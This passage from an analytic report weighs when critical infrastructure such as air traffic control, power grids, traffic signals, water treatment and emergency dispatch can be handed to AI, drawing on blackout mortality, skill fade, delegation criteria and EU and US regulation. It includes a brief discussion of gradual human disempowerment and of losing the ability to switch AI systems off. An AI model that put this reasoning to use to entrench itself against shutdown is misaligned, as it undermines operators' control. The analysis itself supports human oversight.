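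The true death toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Most were women aged 85 and over. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths, but its interval ran from −35 to 330, so it could not rule out zero.

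Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess of deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. They suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have anyway. A short rise is also harder to detect over a week because the week includes several ordinary days. Both explanations are reasonable, and the deaths data alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

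Nearly all of Spain's 48.6 million people were without power for about ten hours, or some 486 million person-hours in total. On these numbers, there was roughly one extra death for every three million person-hours. At that rate, a five-day blackout would cause 12 times as many deaths, or around 2,000. The real figure would probably be much higher, because five days would outlast most batteries and fuel supplies, and the 2025 blackout came in mild weather. But we cannot tell from one event how steeply the harm would rise.

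### The dependence argument

A fallback that works on the day of a handover may not work ten years later. An operator can gradually lose the ability to switch a system off, even if the law still gives it the right to do so. The argument has five steps:

1. Automation does the work more cheaply than people.
2. The operator cuts staff and stops maintaining manual equipment.
3. The remaining staff lose skills they no longer use.
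4. Demand grows beyond what people could handle.
5. Switching off becomes more expensive than tolerating a fault, so the operator leaves a faulty system running.

The claimed saving is plausible, but nobody has shown it for air traffic control, where the most advanced AI agents have directed only simulated aircraft. Much of the saving would come from employing fewer controllers, so an operator that keeps enough of them to take over again from the AI would save much less.

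*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As competition pushes institutions to replace that work with AI, people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden failure or seizure of power. The argument is theoretical. Competition is also weaker in air traffic control, because the FAA has no rival that could take its flights, but a tight budget could have much the same effect.

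During the American government shutdown of late 2025, about 13,000 air traffic controllers were working without pay, and as absences rose to between 20 and 40 per cent, the FAA cut flights at 40 major airports, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). An automated system would have spared passengers those cuts, but it would also have reduced the influence of the people who run the service by removing one way they can make others notice that something is wrong.

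#### What happens to equipment and skills

The Iberian blackout offers some evidence that manual capacity shrinks. Some Spanish ambulance services still had older VHF radios that could have replaced the failing phone networks, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how. Landline phones have also become less dependable in power cuts because companies are replacing copper lines with fibre. In both cases, the fallback was lost unintentionally because a better technology met everyday needs.

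Engineers have been familiar with the idea that skills fade since *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator. The operator has to take over when the automation fails, which requires skill in controlling the process and diagnosing the fault. But someone who has only watched the automation gets little practice at either. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting.

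Later measurements suggest that some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids off.

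The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average miss was nearly 4,700 feet.

The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated by hand, so it cannot show how much of this trouble came from automation. A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues measured the loss more directly. Pilots were trained to a good standard and tested again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

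This pattern is worrying for air traffic control because a controller's job consists mostly of mental tasks, such as predicting where aircraft will be and remembering which instructions are outstanding. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, but a controller hired after a handover might never have learned to do the job manually.

In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic after a faulty airspeed reading led the automation to hand control back to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. Refresher practice alone would not have been enough if the crew had never learned to do this properly.

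#### Growth in demand and the cost of switching off

Parts of the electricity grid have already grown beyond what their operators can control. Power Magazine reports that neither the Spanish grid operator nor the local distributors could monitor or control most rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected together and made the cascade worse. Nobody could run millions of such devices by hand. Growth of this kind is still a prediction in air traffic. If AI allows more flights, airlines will probably schedule them, and passengers will arrange their work and holidays around them.

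An example shows why the final step could follow. A control centre handles 2,000 flights a day with an AI system, and engineers find a fault that adds $2 million a day to the expected cost of accidents. Each cancelled flight costs $20,000. If controllers can handle 1,950 flights by hand, switching the system off costs $1 million a day and is the right decision. If they can handle only 1,000, switching it off costs $20 million a day, and the operator will be tempted to leave the faulty system running. That would be the cheaper choice by these figures, because the mistake was made earlier, when manual capacity was allowed to fall so far.

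The FAA's decision to stop every departure in the country in November 2026, despite the enormous cost, gives some reason for optimism. But the fault that prompted it was obvious, and everyone expected a quick repair. The dependence argument is more convincing for a fault that causes a slight, disputed increase in risk and would take months to fix. It is weaker if the operator can return to an earlier version of the software or reduce traffic for a while, since the operator then has options between running everything and running nothing.

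### When irreversible automation is acceptable

Societies already depend on automation that they cannot reverse. Nobody could run a modern grid without relays, because people react too slowly to replace them. Few people regard this as a dangerous loss of control, and the Iberian investigation called for more automatic equipment. If being irreversible were enough to rule out automation, it would rule out today's electricity supply.

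This reply is right about relays, which are easy to replace. When one is faulty, an engineer can install another and test it against a written specification while the thousands of others keep working. But an operator who depends on one supplier's general-purpose model may have no alternative ready, and may not understand the fault well enough to know whether a new version has removed it.

Being able to replace a system can therefore matter more than being able to return to manual work. For functions that are too fast for people, the fallback has to be another machine, such as a simpler, less efficient controller. The fallback needs its own testing and maintenance, and it must not share the fault that disabled the main system.

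### The cost of keeping a fallback

For slower functions, people can still provide the fallback, and the loss estimate gives a limit on what it is worth. In the earlier example, restoring service in five hours instead of five days saved $23 million a year, which would pay for 115 reserve controllers if each costs $200,000 a year. The true value is higher if harm rises with time, and lower if the reserve staff cannot restore service in five hours.

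Reserve staff who only watch the automation will not stay ready. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7 per cent when they flew with neither the autopilot nor its guidance display. To stay ready, controllers would have to direct real traffic by hand on regular shifts. If they handled one shift in five this way, the centre would lose roughly a fifth of the benefit of automation.

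Drills are cheaper but leave longer gaps between practice sessions. The Iberian panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years, as well as voice links that work for 24 hours without public networks. Three years may be reasonable for checking equipment and cooperation between companies, but it is much too long for individual skills that can fade in four months. American pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months without practice, and that limit is a more suitable starting point for controllers.

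A cap on traffic protects the ability to switch the system off, but how much it limits flights depends on what controllers must be able to handle without the system. If they must run the full schedule by hand, automation can add no flights. A looser cap would limit the number of aircraft in the air to what the available controllers could land safely. Airlines could then use some of the extra capacity, but there would be mass cancellations whenever the system was off. The FAA's 2025 flight cuts suggest how unpopular even a modest limit can be when it arrives suddenly. The cuts began at 4 per cent, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights within days. A permanent cap would be less disruptive, because airlines would never have sold those seats.

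An electricity operator needs more than reserve staff to protect people, since a restart takes hours even when it goes well. It also makes sense to reduce the harm done in each hour without power, with batteries for home medical equipment, generators at hospitals and fuel stations that can pump without the grid. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout, and they recommend keeping records of patients who depend on electrical devices at home. These records and a stock of charged batteries would cost little compared with a new power station.

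Maintaining a fallback costs money every year but helps only in the rare year when the system fails, so it is an obvious target for cuts. A fair comparison with human operators has to include this cost in the price of automation. If the automated system is then no cheaper than the people it replaced, the apparent saving came from giving up the fallback.

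## Which functions could be handed over

An operator who has estimated the cost of the fallback still has to decide whether a function is safe to hand over. That decision also depends on authority, reliability, scale and necessity. Six questions cover these factors.

| | Question | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Can engineers state precisely what counts as success? | Qualified inspectors who review the same decision agree on whether it was right |
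| Reversibility | Can someone correct an error before it causes harm? | Noticing and undoing the error takes less time than the harm takes to arrive |
| Enforcement | Can an independent mechanism enforce the operating limits? | A separate device or program, with its own data, blocks forbidden actions |
| Evidence | Is there enough evidence for the failure rate the function requires? | Records, tests and proofs support that rate for the current version |
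| Fallback | Is a fallback ready? | The fallback has recently run the function at today's level of demand |
| Containment | Will a failure stay local? | Each site can cut itself off and continue alone |

When a function should not be handed over completely, AI can usually still help with it, but with less authority. For example, if a mistaken switching command could black out a town, the software can propose the command and wait for an engineer to approve it, provided that the engineer has the time and information to judge it.

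### Which answers can compensate for others

The amount of evidence an operator needs depends on the other answers. If errors are easy to reverse and affect only one road junction, one failure a month may be tolerable. By the 3/n rule, about 90 days without a failure would support that rate, compared with the three billion failure-free hours needed to support aviation's limit on catastrophic failures. Independent enforcement also reduces the evidence needed, because the complicated system can then make some dangerous choices without causing harm. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies that covers placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment in this way.

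Enforcing limits on what the software can choose can partly make up for a vague definition of success. Engineers may disagree about how long a bus should wait for a cyclist, but if every available plan gives pedestrians enough time to cross, a poor choice only delays people by minutes. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because testers need a definition of success to score the results.

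Two gaps are much harder to make up for. When nobody can reverse an error in time, a safeguard must block the dangerous action beforehand. A fallback is not enough, because it restores the service without undoing the harm. When people cannot go without the service, the operator needs a fallback however rarely the system fails. A system that fails once in 50 years will eventually fail, perhaps after everyone who could run the function by hand has retired.

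A very low failure rate can in principle compensate for poor containment. In the model with 20 control centres, a central system that eliminated all local failures was worthwhile if it failed less than once in about 1,700 days. But demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 14 years without a failure. Few suppliers leave their software unchanged for that long, so in practice operators need containment.

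### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Security agencies from seven countries have given similar advice about operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners including Britain, Australia and Germany. The document is firmest about large language models, advising that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

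The guidance is more open to other kinds of AI. It describes predictive models as typically used in the layers close to the equipment, and language models in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also set thresholds in advance for switching back, and preferably send data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the plant's network.

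CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI. Its fictional example of a good proposal is a system to predict generator failures, with measurable goals of 30 days' warning, 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs.

The guidance is voluntary. It dates from December 2025, so it does not account for the stronger models released since. Those models may invent facts less often, but an operator who wants to let one make safety decisions would still need evidence of its failure rate in that job. Better scores on general tests do not provide that evidence.

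### Seven functions compared

The table applies the six questions to current AI systems. "Partly" means the answer depends on the site or the type of decision.

| Function | Specification | Reversibility | Enforcement | Evidence | Fallback | Containment | Authority that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-signal timing | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for delay | Yes | Yes, if junctions can run alone | Action under supervision |
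| Air traffic flow planning | Partly | Usually | Partly | Little | Yes | No | Advice |
| Aircraft separation | Partly | Often not | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Shadow trials only |
| Automatic grid stabilisation | Yes | No | Yes | Fixed rules: yes. Learned models: no | Another machine | Partly | Fixed rules: action without routine supervision. Learned models: advice on settings |
| Grid restoration | Partly | Often not | Partly | Little | Yes | Partly | Advice |
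| Water-treatment dosing | Yes | Usually | Yes | Fixed rules: yes. Learned models: little | Yes | Yes | Fixed rules: action under supervision. Learned models: action after approval |
| Emergency dispatch | No | Often not | Partly | Little | Yes | Partly | Advice |

### Traffic-signal timing

Signal timing is the best candidate of the seven because mistakes usually do little harm. If a junction handles 2,000 vehicles an hour and a bad plan delays each by 30 seconds, running that plan for ten minutes adds just under three hours of delay in total. The monitor in the roadside cabinet prevents conflicting greens even if the software commands them.

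Engineers can also restrict the software's choices. At the busiest junction in Marin County, California, an AI controller has run the signals since August 2025. It tracks vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowable plans, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

The benefit of a learned controller depends on what it replaces. A fixed-time signal follows a schedule regardless of traffic, while an actuated signal uses detectors to adjust its green times as vehicles arrive. In the simulation in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46.3 per cent compared with fixed timing and by 34.4 per cent compared with actuated control. These figures imply that actuated control, a much older technology than learned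 control, had about 18 per cent less delay than fixed timing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller with a tougher baseline, an actuated controller that the researchers had optimised. The learned controller still reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel through the junction. This test was also a simulation, and according to the paper, several challenges remain before such controllers are ready for use on real streets.

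#### Field results

Most of the published field results come from organisations that built, sold or bought the system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026), reports that new timings based on GPS data reduced delay by up to 30 per cent and stops by up to 40 per cent across several corridors in Oakland County, Michigan. University of Michigan researchers ran the study, and their university had designed the system.

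Headline figures often give the best result instead of the average. Andrews (2025) reports in *Tucson cuts congestion by 46 percent with AI* that peak delays fell by "up to" 46 per cent in Tucson, Arizona, where more than 80 junctions use NoTraffic's platform. An earlier installation on one Tucson road cut delays by 23 per cent on average. Dubai's roads authority announced improvements of 16 to 37 per cent in traffic flow and an overall improvement of 10 to 20 per cent in travel times (Khaleej Times, *Dubai*, 2025).

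*Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that average speed on major roads rose by 15.6 per cent and average travel time fell by 32.5 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 15.6 per cent rise in speed shortens a journey over a fixed distance by only about 13.5 per cent. The two averages may cover different roads or hours, but a reader cannot tell which one describes a typical trip.

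Missouri City, Texas, provides a better check because the city took its own measurements. In spring 2026 it evaluated NoTraffic's software at 16 signals along a state highway. NoTraffic's *Missouri City Cuts Corridor Delay as Traffic Surges 15%* reports that delay fell by 10.3 per cent and red-light running by 45 per cent, based on a before-and-after comparison using sensors. Three teams of city staff also timed their trips along the route on paired Tuesdays, so they did not have to rely on the supplier's sensors. The evaluation was still not fully independent, because the city was the customer.

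In the largest comparison, which covers China's 100 most congested cities, adaptive signals using large-scale traffic data shortened peak-hour trips by 11 per cent and off-peak trips by 8 per cent. Trip times include driving between junctions, so they should fall by a smaller percentage than delay at signals. Overall, the evidence makes a moderate benefit likely, but it does not show that the 30 or 40 per cent reported in some headlines is typical.

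Before-and-after studies can overstate or understate a benefit. INRIX's *How to run a defensible before and after signal timing study*, a guide from a traffic-data company, warns about unusual days, new developments and changes in commuting. In Missouri City, traffic growth probably hid some of the benefit. A city could remove much of this uncertainty by switching between the old and new timings in randomly chosen weeks and asking a university with no stake in the product to analyse the results.

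The evidence supports letting software retime signals under supervision, within limits that the roadside control cabinet enforces. Before a city stops supervising it, engineers should have results from at least a year of operation, including festivals, storms and sensor failures. They also need to measure injuries, pedestrian waiting times and ambulance journeys, since software can reduce average delay by making people on side streets wait longer. A few junctions have too few injuries in a single season to show much, so cities would have to pool their data.

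### Air traffic

The evidence supports using AI only to advise on flow planning. Managers can correct many errors while flights are still on the ground, and they can fall back on their existing tools. But success is hard to define because a plan that minimises total delay may put most of that delay on one airline or airport. Failures are also hard to contain now that the FAA is extending SMART to every high-altitude centre.

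The FAA could justify giving SMART more authority by setting a benchmark and then publishing SMART's results on days with severe weather, including how often managers rejected a recommendation and who turned out to be right. The FAA would also need a separate program to reject any plan that sends a centre more aircraft than it can handle. A sensible next step would be to let SMART reroute flights that have not yet departed, in one region and under supervision.

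Aircraft separation is much further from a handover. Inspectors can measure the distance between two aircraft exactly, but that distance does not fully define success. Project Bluebird's agents never let aircraft get closer than the minimum distance, yet they still failed on safety. There may also be only seconds to correct an error. A monitor can block a bad instruction but may then have to find a safe one itself.

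The current evidence supports only shadow trials, except for the onboard collision warning, because its task is so narrow. An agent would need to pass every part of the controllers' examination on unseen exercises, including radio failures and storms, and then perform well in a long shadow trial. After that, it could propose instructions in quiet airspace for a controller to approve. Supervised action should come later, with an independent monitor and traffic limited to what the controllers on duty could handle without the agent.

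### Electricity

Automatic grid stabilisation happens too fast for people to approve each action, so relays already act alone on tasks that engineers can fully specify and test. Learned models have not met that standard. Knuckey warns in the trade press that careless use of AI risks "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism", adding chance to equipment that should always respond the same way.

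This argument is strong against language models, whose engineers usually build some randomness into the answers. It is weaker against a small trained model, which can give the same output for the same input every time, although that output may still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers already run small models for tasks such as load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state.

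For grid protection, a learned model could suggest settings for engineers to test before loading them into the relays. Before the model could act alone, engineers would need proof that its outputs stay within safe bounds for every possible input. The model should also have a fixed limit on the size of each change, since such a limit kept the grid simulated by Tapia and colleagues out of its worst state.

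#### Managing demand

Adjusting customers' demand is easier to hand over, because a building stays warm for a while after its heating slows down. In RAND's model of a cold week in Europe, AI-controlled heating and cooling had clear benefits. In the same model, shifting consumption to cheaper hours, such as running a washing machine in the evening, improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

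*The use of AI for improving energy security* is based on research that used PyPSA, a computer model of power systems. It found no evidence that AI on the grid's side of the customer's meter was effective, though it notes that the limits of its method may explain this. It also found that combining several uses of AI did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. Such a model can estimate what happens to the grid if buildings use less power, but it cannot show that AI software will achieve that saving in a real building.

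In a field test in Phoenix, Arizona, software slowed down flexible computing jobs on a cluster of 256 AI processors during peak electricity demand, cutting the cluster's power use by 25 per cent over three hours. The team that developed the method ran the test, and one cluster uses very little power compared with a city. But the design does well on most of the six questions, because the jobs can speed up again afterwards and a failure affects only one site.

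The evidence therefore supports supervised action for demand management, as long as customers' minimum requirements are fixed limits. RAND warns that a system told only to maximise grid performance might divert power from older, less efficient homes. A minimum indoor temperature enforced by the building's own thermostat would prevent this.

#### Restoring power after a blackout

Restoring power allows more time for human judgement, but each blackout damages a different part of the grid, so past examples are a limited guide. *AI for the Grid*, from the American policy research centre CSIS, argues that AI tools can help operators restore service quickly by turning large amounts of data into decisions. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a group of AI agents that analyse a power system and explain the results to operators in ordinary language. Both support trying AI as an adviser,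 although neither is a field test of restoration.

Sharma and Pursiainen would require a person to approve each high-consequence step. These checks could slow the return of power after a blackout. If a restart needs 60 steps, each check takes two minutes, and everyone's power is delayed by the full two hours, a country of Spain's size would lose about 97 million more person-hours of electricity. At the 2025 blackout's rough rate of one extra death per three million person-hours, the delay would cause about 32 more deaths.

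Engineers can avoid much of the delay from checking each switching step by checking the next one while the grid settles after the last. A wrong step could black out an area they have just reconnected, which may lose more time than the check takes. For now, the software should only advise. Letting it prepare whole switching sequences for approval would be justified if it performed well in black-start exercises, including some in which the testers had corrupted its data or cut its telephone links.

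### Water treatment and emergency dispatch

Waterworks add chemicals such as chlorine to kill germs, and staff can state the safe range for each as a number. Treated water often spends hours in tanks before it reaches homes, so staff have time to correct a mistake. In February 2021, the setting for lye at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, rose from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Officials blamed an intruder, although later accounts suggested an employee's error. An operator noticed the change and reversed it at once, and officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers.

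A waterworks can install a chlorine pump that is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, which protects customers even if the software and its monitor fail. The pump does not protect them from too little chlorine, so the waterworks also needs a separate analyser that closes the outlet when treatment is inadequate, and enough stored water to last through a repair.

Simple controllers at water treatment works already adjust chemical doses automatically under supervision. A learned model might choose better doses when the river water changes, but the new conditions may be missing from its training data, and CISA warns that models can become less accurate as conditions change. For now, the model should propose a dose for an operator to approve. Successful side-by-side trials at several works, lasting through floods and droughts, could justify letting it set doses within a narrow range under supervision.

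Emergency dispatchers face a harder problem, because they have to rank calls using incomplete information. Two experienced dispatchers may disagree about which of two patients needs the last available ambulance. If the software makes the wrong choice, a correction ten minutes later may be too late. A fault in the model could also affect every dispatch centre that uses it, possibly during a disaster, when calls are most numerous.

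Accurate software does not always improve the service. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93 per cent of confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence supports using software to advise dispatchers, who should remain free to ignore the advice. Trials that showed more patients surviving could justify letting software send an ambulance under human supervision. Letting it refuse or downgrade a call would need much stronger evidence, because a mistake could be fatal.

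### The cost of not delegating

Critics of these limits can point out that refusing to delegate also causes deaths and disrupts service. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller was alone and had to move between two workstations, which an automated system would not have had to do. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* quotes an engineer from the Electric Power Research Institute who says that grid operators have more data and more possible scenarios to consider, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen, who favour human oversight, acknowledge that people under stress make more mistakes and pay attention to fewer things.

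Outdated signal timing also costs money on ordinary days. American engineers often review timings only every two to five years, even though traffic changes much sooner. The University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* (2024) puts the annual cost of congestion at signalised junctions at $22.9 billion. Better timing would recover only part of that sum, but waiting for perfect evidence would forgo that part every year.

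This objection is right that the existing service is the proper standard of comparison. An AI system that makes mistakes may still be better than a tired controller. But the comparison must cover the full harm under each arrangement:

harm from wrong decisions + harm from outages + harm from service not provided

The last item includes the added risk to passengers who drive because a controller shortage has cut their flights, since driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying. The estimate for AI must also include faults that affect many sites and the skills that staff lose over time.

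Suppose controllers at one centre make one serious error per 100,000 hours on fully staffed shifts and four on short-staffed shifts, which make up a fifth of all hours. Suppose also that an AI system makes two per 100,000 hours at any time of day.

| Arrangement | Serious errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Controllers at all hours, with the current shortages | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 |
| AI at all hours | 2.0 |
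| AI only during short-staffed hours | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Controllers at all hours, fully staffed | 1.0 |

The AI system is worse than the controllers on average, but using it only during short-staffed hours would cut serious errors by a quarter. Full staffing would be better still, so the comparison must also include hiring, which costs money and takes years. Cheaper measures, such as the working visual alert that the Zurich controller lacked, may help sooner without taking authority from anyone.

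Using AI only when staff are scarce means relying on it when the fewest people can take over if it fails. The centre would have to limit traffic during those hours to what those staff could handle without AI, which would reduce the benefit.

The operator also knows much more about its controllers' error rate than about the AI system's. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system makes fewer than four serious errors per 100,000 hours would take 75,000 hours without a serious error. A shadow trial across 15 blocks of airspace could log those hours in about seven months. But a system with a true rate of two per 100,000 hours would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing them without a serious error, so a convincing trial would probably take longer.

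The effect of waiting for the trial results depends on the AI system's true error rate. If the rate is two errors per 100,000 short-staffed hours, immediate use avoids two errors over that many hours, but if it is ten, immediate use adds six. Immediate use therefore reduces the expected number of errors only if the operator is more than 75 per cent confident that the lower rate is correct.

More frequent shortages do not change this threshold, because they increase the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. The threshold falls when the existing service is more dangerous. If short-staffed controllers made eight errors per 100,000 hours instead of four, the operator would need to be only 25 per cent confident. The case for early delegation is strongest where people are already performing very badly and the operator cannot quickly hire staff or reduce demand. Even then, it makes sense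 to start at one centre and set a date for handing the work back, so that a wrong decision affects fewer people and the controllers keep their skills.

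## Public oversight: permission, monitoring and investigation

An operator that judges its own trial has reasons to be lenient, because it has already paid for the system, promised savings and perhaps stopped hiring controllers. Public oversight gives an outside body the power to grant permission, monitor performance, withdraw authority and investigate failures.

The FAA extended SMART nationwide before its planned evaluation had ended. Members of Congress could write letters and ask questions at hearings, but the agency did not need a permit from a separate regulator.

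Monitoring also works better when an outside body does it. If a fault appears once a year at each of 20 centres, each manager sees one event, while a regulator who receives every report sees 20. An outside body must also be able to withdraw a faulty system, because an operator that depends on it may leave it running. If the operator investigates an accident alone, the managers who chose the system may be judging their own decision.

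### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that, for infrastructure, this class covers AI used as a "safety component" in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A power company's software is therefore not high-risk merely because the company provides a critical service.

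The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, performance or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

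A tool that recommends green times probably falls outside the high-risk class, because the roadside monitor would still block conflicting greens. A learned model that sets chlorine doses probably falls inside it, even if the supplier sells it as a way to save chemicals. A solar forecast for a grid control room is harder to classify. A bad forecast could leave too little spare generation, but people would lose power only if engineers and automatic reserves also failed to make up the difference. The law does not specify how many other safeguards a supplier may assume when judging whether a failure "would endanger" anyone.

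The wording also seems to leave a gap where equipment is damaged. The general definition covers property, but the exception that brings efficiency software back into the class mentions only health and safety. Software sold solely to optimise a grid might therefore escape the high-risk duties even if a fault in it could wreck a transformer.

#### What the duties require

Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them in use. Under Article 14 of the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. A supplier can meet part of the oversight duty by building in limits that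 the system cannot override.

These requirements suit traffic signals better than a power grid, which has no safe state. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk but doesn't set a minimum for how much time a person must have to react, so inspectors would have to check that nobody is relying on a stop button that takes effect too late.

The Act does not create a permit for infrastructure AI either. Suppliers check their own systems against the requirements and declare that they comply. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. National authorities can demand documents and order a dangerous system off the market, but they usually act after the supplier has put it there.

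The July law put the European Commission's AI Office in sole charge of many systems whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model. But it left the infrastructure uses on the high-risk list with national authorities.

#### Postponed dates and older systems

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed infrastructure uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

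A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's signal software, must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private grid company's software may have no final deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to put off major safety improvements, which would bring the whole system under the Act.

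### Aviation rules in Europe

The Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Civil aviation has its own safety law, and the Act's main duties do not apply directly to AI in aviation products covered by that law. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The July law extended this instruction to more parts of aviation law.

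The amended Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies only a handful of the Act's articles to AI in aviation equipment. One of them lets countries allow tests under real conditions if the developer first agrees a test plan with the responsible authority. White & Case's legal summary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) is therefore misleading when it gives August 2028 as the starting date for such AI.

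The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels according to how the work is divided between people and machines. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example in air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Helps a person, who makes the decision | A tool suggests a reroute |
| 2: human–AI teaming | Carries out tasks alongside a person, who monitors it | An agent sends routine instructions that a controller has assigned to it |
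| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts by itself, with or without the possibility of a human override | An agent runs a block of airspace |

EASA's detailed 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 and has no legal force. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposal for formal AI specifications, which covers the same two levels. Neither document would give the developer of a Level 3 controller a route to approval.

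### American regulators

The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, which makes outside permission difficult. Since 2005, a separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has supervised the part of the agency that runs the control centres. But both report to the same administrator, who can be under political pressure to cut delays. Britain divides the work more clearly. NATS runs most of the service, the Civil Aviation Authority regulates it, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates accidents.

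In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. This distinction is sensible because only a fixed model can build up a record under the 3/n rule. But the roadmap guides future work and does not set a test that a system such as SMART must pass.

After the north-eastern blackout of 2003, Congress made reliability standards for the main electricity grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. The standards require certified operators in the control rooms and tests of software changes on the most important control systems. They apply whether or not the software uses AI, but they do not require a permit for each new tool. They also do not cover local distribution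 networks, to which most rooftop solar panels connect.

A single American rule for AI in all critical infrastructure would cover too much. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an analysis from early 2024, points out that the government's 16 official sectors include casinos, film-making and cosmetics. By its count, three of the sectors make up more than half of the economy. The categories are broad because the government designed them for sharing information about threats. With a separate permit for each function, a regulator could license software that switches power lines without also regulating software that schedules hotel cleaners.

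#### Montana's law

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act, a law on AI-controlled infrastructure, on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act takes its list of facilities from an older law on trespassing, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025). The list includes power stations, grid control centres, waterworks, gas facilities, dams, freight terminals and telephone exchanges, but does not name road signals or air traffic control.

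The Act requires very little of companies that let critical AI control critical infrastructure. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company must write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system" and consider a recognised framework, such as that of the American standards institute NIST. The section sets no deadline, requires no tests and assigns nobody to check the policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

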